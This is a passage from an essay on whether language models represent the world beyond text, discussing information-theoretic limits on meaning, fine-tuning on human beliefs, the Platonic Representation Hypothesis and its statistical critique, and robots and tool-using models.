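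How much text can carry is partly a mathematical question. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, consider a speaker who intends a meaning M and produces an utterance U in a context C, which includes everything else about the situation. The uncertainty that the utterance leaves about the meaning has two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U).

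The first is the uncertainty that would remain even for a listener who knew the context, and the second is the uncertainty that only the context can resolve. If an utterance has two equally likely meanings and only the context could decide between them, nobody who has just the words can be right more than half the time, however much text they have read. The paper derives a general upper limit of this kind.

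Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun that is obvious from the situation, so "have gum?" can mean "do you have gum?" Cheng and Cotterell trained decoders to recover the pronoun from six models' activations on 904,996 lines of television dialogue, 20.3% of which had a missing pronoun. The theoretical limit was about 93%. A baseline that used the pronoun if there was one, and otherwise guessed "I", scored 85%, and the models' activations added little to that.

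This limit is real, but it concerns what a speaker meant on one occasion. Someone who reads a single line of a script has the same trouble, even though their thoughts are about people and gum. The result does not show that a model's signals can't be about coconuts in general. Cheng and Cotterell also measured only what a decoder could recover, and they say that whether a system uses such information is a separate question.

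Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument for the other condition is that fine-tuning for accuracy gives a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the facts. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* replies that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards what people believe, as expressed in their texts and ratings. The paper holds that before fine-tuning, a model's activations represent only how often words occur together.

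The objection has force because, in Williams's example, raters who hadn't heard about the move to Kraków would reward "Warsaw". A signal's match with the facts explains its reward only if we add that the raters believed the facts, so the match's role seems to be mediated by their beliefs. But animals' rewards have intermediaries too. A rat's learning depends partly on how food tastes, and a sweetener with no food value can mislead it. So an intermediary doesn't by itself rule out content about the world. Whether a signal has such content depends, as it did for persuasive falsehoods, on whether the facts explain why the raters preferred some answers. Even the objection's conclusion takes us beyond text, because what people believe is a fact about people.

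Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone is sometimes enough for a model to represent the world beyond text. Their best case is the Othello network, which learned to track a board that its training text never described. But the list of moves determines the board, so the board can't differ from what the text implies, whereas a description of Poland can be out of date. The Othello network therefore shows that a model can represent what its text implies, but not what happens when the text and the world disagree.

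### Do models converge on one reality?

A network trained only on photographs has learned nothing from the statistics of words. If its internal structure still matched a language model's, the natural explanation would be that the photographs and the texts depict the same world. In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models become larger and more capable, their activations grow more alike, even between images and text, because the models are all approximating the same underlying reality.

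Researchers compare two networks by giving them matched items, such as photographs and their captions, and checking whether items that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. Some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities. Another counts how many of each item's k nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can score higher by chance. Even if two networks are unrelated, the expected score on some whole-pattern measures is above 0, and it rises with d/n, where d is the number of units in a layer and n the number of items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, which gives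 luck many more opportunities. Shared neighbours are less of a problem, because the overlap expected by chance is

k / (n − 1),

which does not depend on the size of the network. With 1,001 items and 10 neighbours it is 1%.

To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each photograph was paired with a random caption, and recalculated the score many times. They counted a real score as 0 unless it was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. When the published method took the best match over all the layers, they did the same with the shuffled data. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence on whole-pattern measures disappeared. Items still had significantly similar neighbours in image and text networks, but the distances between those neighbours didn't match. For example, "wolf" might be the nearest neighbour of "dog" in two networks, but 1 unit away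 in one and 3 in the other, while "car" is 10 units from "dog" in the first and 4 in the second.

Gröger and colleagues call their more modest conclusion the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the evidence for the original hypothesis was shared neighbours, but the hypothesis claimed a much stronger kind of agreement.

Landau and Keren argue that even perfect alignment would not show what the models represent. They describe the 2026 result, not quite accurately, as a proof about chance correlations between activations and outside properties. It concerns chance similarity between two networks, but their main argument doesn't depend on that description. Alignment compares one set of internal states with another, so the disjunction problem arises for both. If a signal in one network could represent either dogs or things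 that look like dogs, finding a similar signal in another network leaves both possibilities open. Agreement also doesn't show that either network is correct, since both could make the same error.

Landau and Keren want researchers to identify which states carry content and find out what those states do when a model performs a task, which seems right. The surviving agreement between images and text is still useful evidence that text preserves some of the world's structure, and this supports the first of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions. But it doesn't show whether either network uses that structure, or whether that network's success depends on the world or only on the captions.

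### Images, tools and consequences

The most capable language models no longer learn from text alone. Many take in images, search the web, run programs or control robots, and developers train some of them on the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, so a camera alone would not solve the octopus's problem. What a model represents again depends on what counted as success in its training. A model trained only to predict missing pixels may represent nothing beyond patterns of pixels, just as one trained to predict words may represent nothing beyond patterns of words.

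The case for representation is stronger for robots that learn from their actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence, which are trained on images, language, the robot's own bodily states and records of movements. Like RT-2's training, this could give internal states functions that concern the world. The case is most convincing when the result of an action affects the training. If a robot only learns to copy recorded movements, it succeeds when it matches the recording, and the position of a cup helps to explain that success only because the person who made the recording was reaching for the cup. If training instead rewards the robot for lifting the cup, the cup's position explains the reward directly.

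A model can also learn from consequences while reading and writing only text. Suppose developers train a model to repair software and reward it when the repaired program works. According to the manual, a settings file is in one folder, but on this computer it is in another. A signal that matches the manual leads to a failed repair, while one that matches the computer leads to a reward. Like the octopus that gets a fish when A finds a coconut, the model succeeds or fails depending on facts that the text can get wrong.

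Adding a search engine to a finished model, like adding the robot in SayCan, would not give the model's internal states new functions without further training. The model might still answer more accurately, because the search results put newer information into its prompt.

Combining a model with tools also makes it less clear where the content is. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the language model, to a planning component, to the temporary state of the whole system, or to a cycle of tool use over time. On Shea's theory, the answer should depend partly on which system's behaviour the feedback stabilized. If developers trained a model together with an external memory, an entry in that memory could have a function in the combined system. If they attached the memory afterwards, an entry would have to get its content in some other way, for example from the model that wrote it.

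Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of these systems may not match human concepts. A model's training is very different from a human life and may favour signals for features of the world that people have no word for. A probe trained to find "latitude" or "true" might then score well on a signal that represents something slightly different, and researchers could mistake the mismatches for the model's errors.
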